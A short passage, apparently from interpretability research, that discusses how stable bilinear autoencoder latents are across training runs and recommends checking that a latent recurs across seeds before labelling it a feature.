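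Dooms and Gauderis argue that overall agreement matters more than agreement between individual latents, because analyses in the product space give the same answer in any basis. That is true of the total readout $p^{\top}\hat{X}p$, but a label, an attribution share or an ablation of one latent depends on the basis. The per-latent scores may also make the latents look less stable than they are. In the earlier paper, latents from different runs scored 0.5 to 0.6, but an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8, because its latents overlap.

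An evaluator can trust a claim about a bilinear autoencoder's subspace more than a claim about one of its latents. Before treating a latent as a feature of the language model, the evaluator should check that it recurs across several runs with different seeds and sparsity penalties. If the latent doesn't recur but the same few directions always appear together, it is better to label the group of directions.
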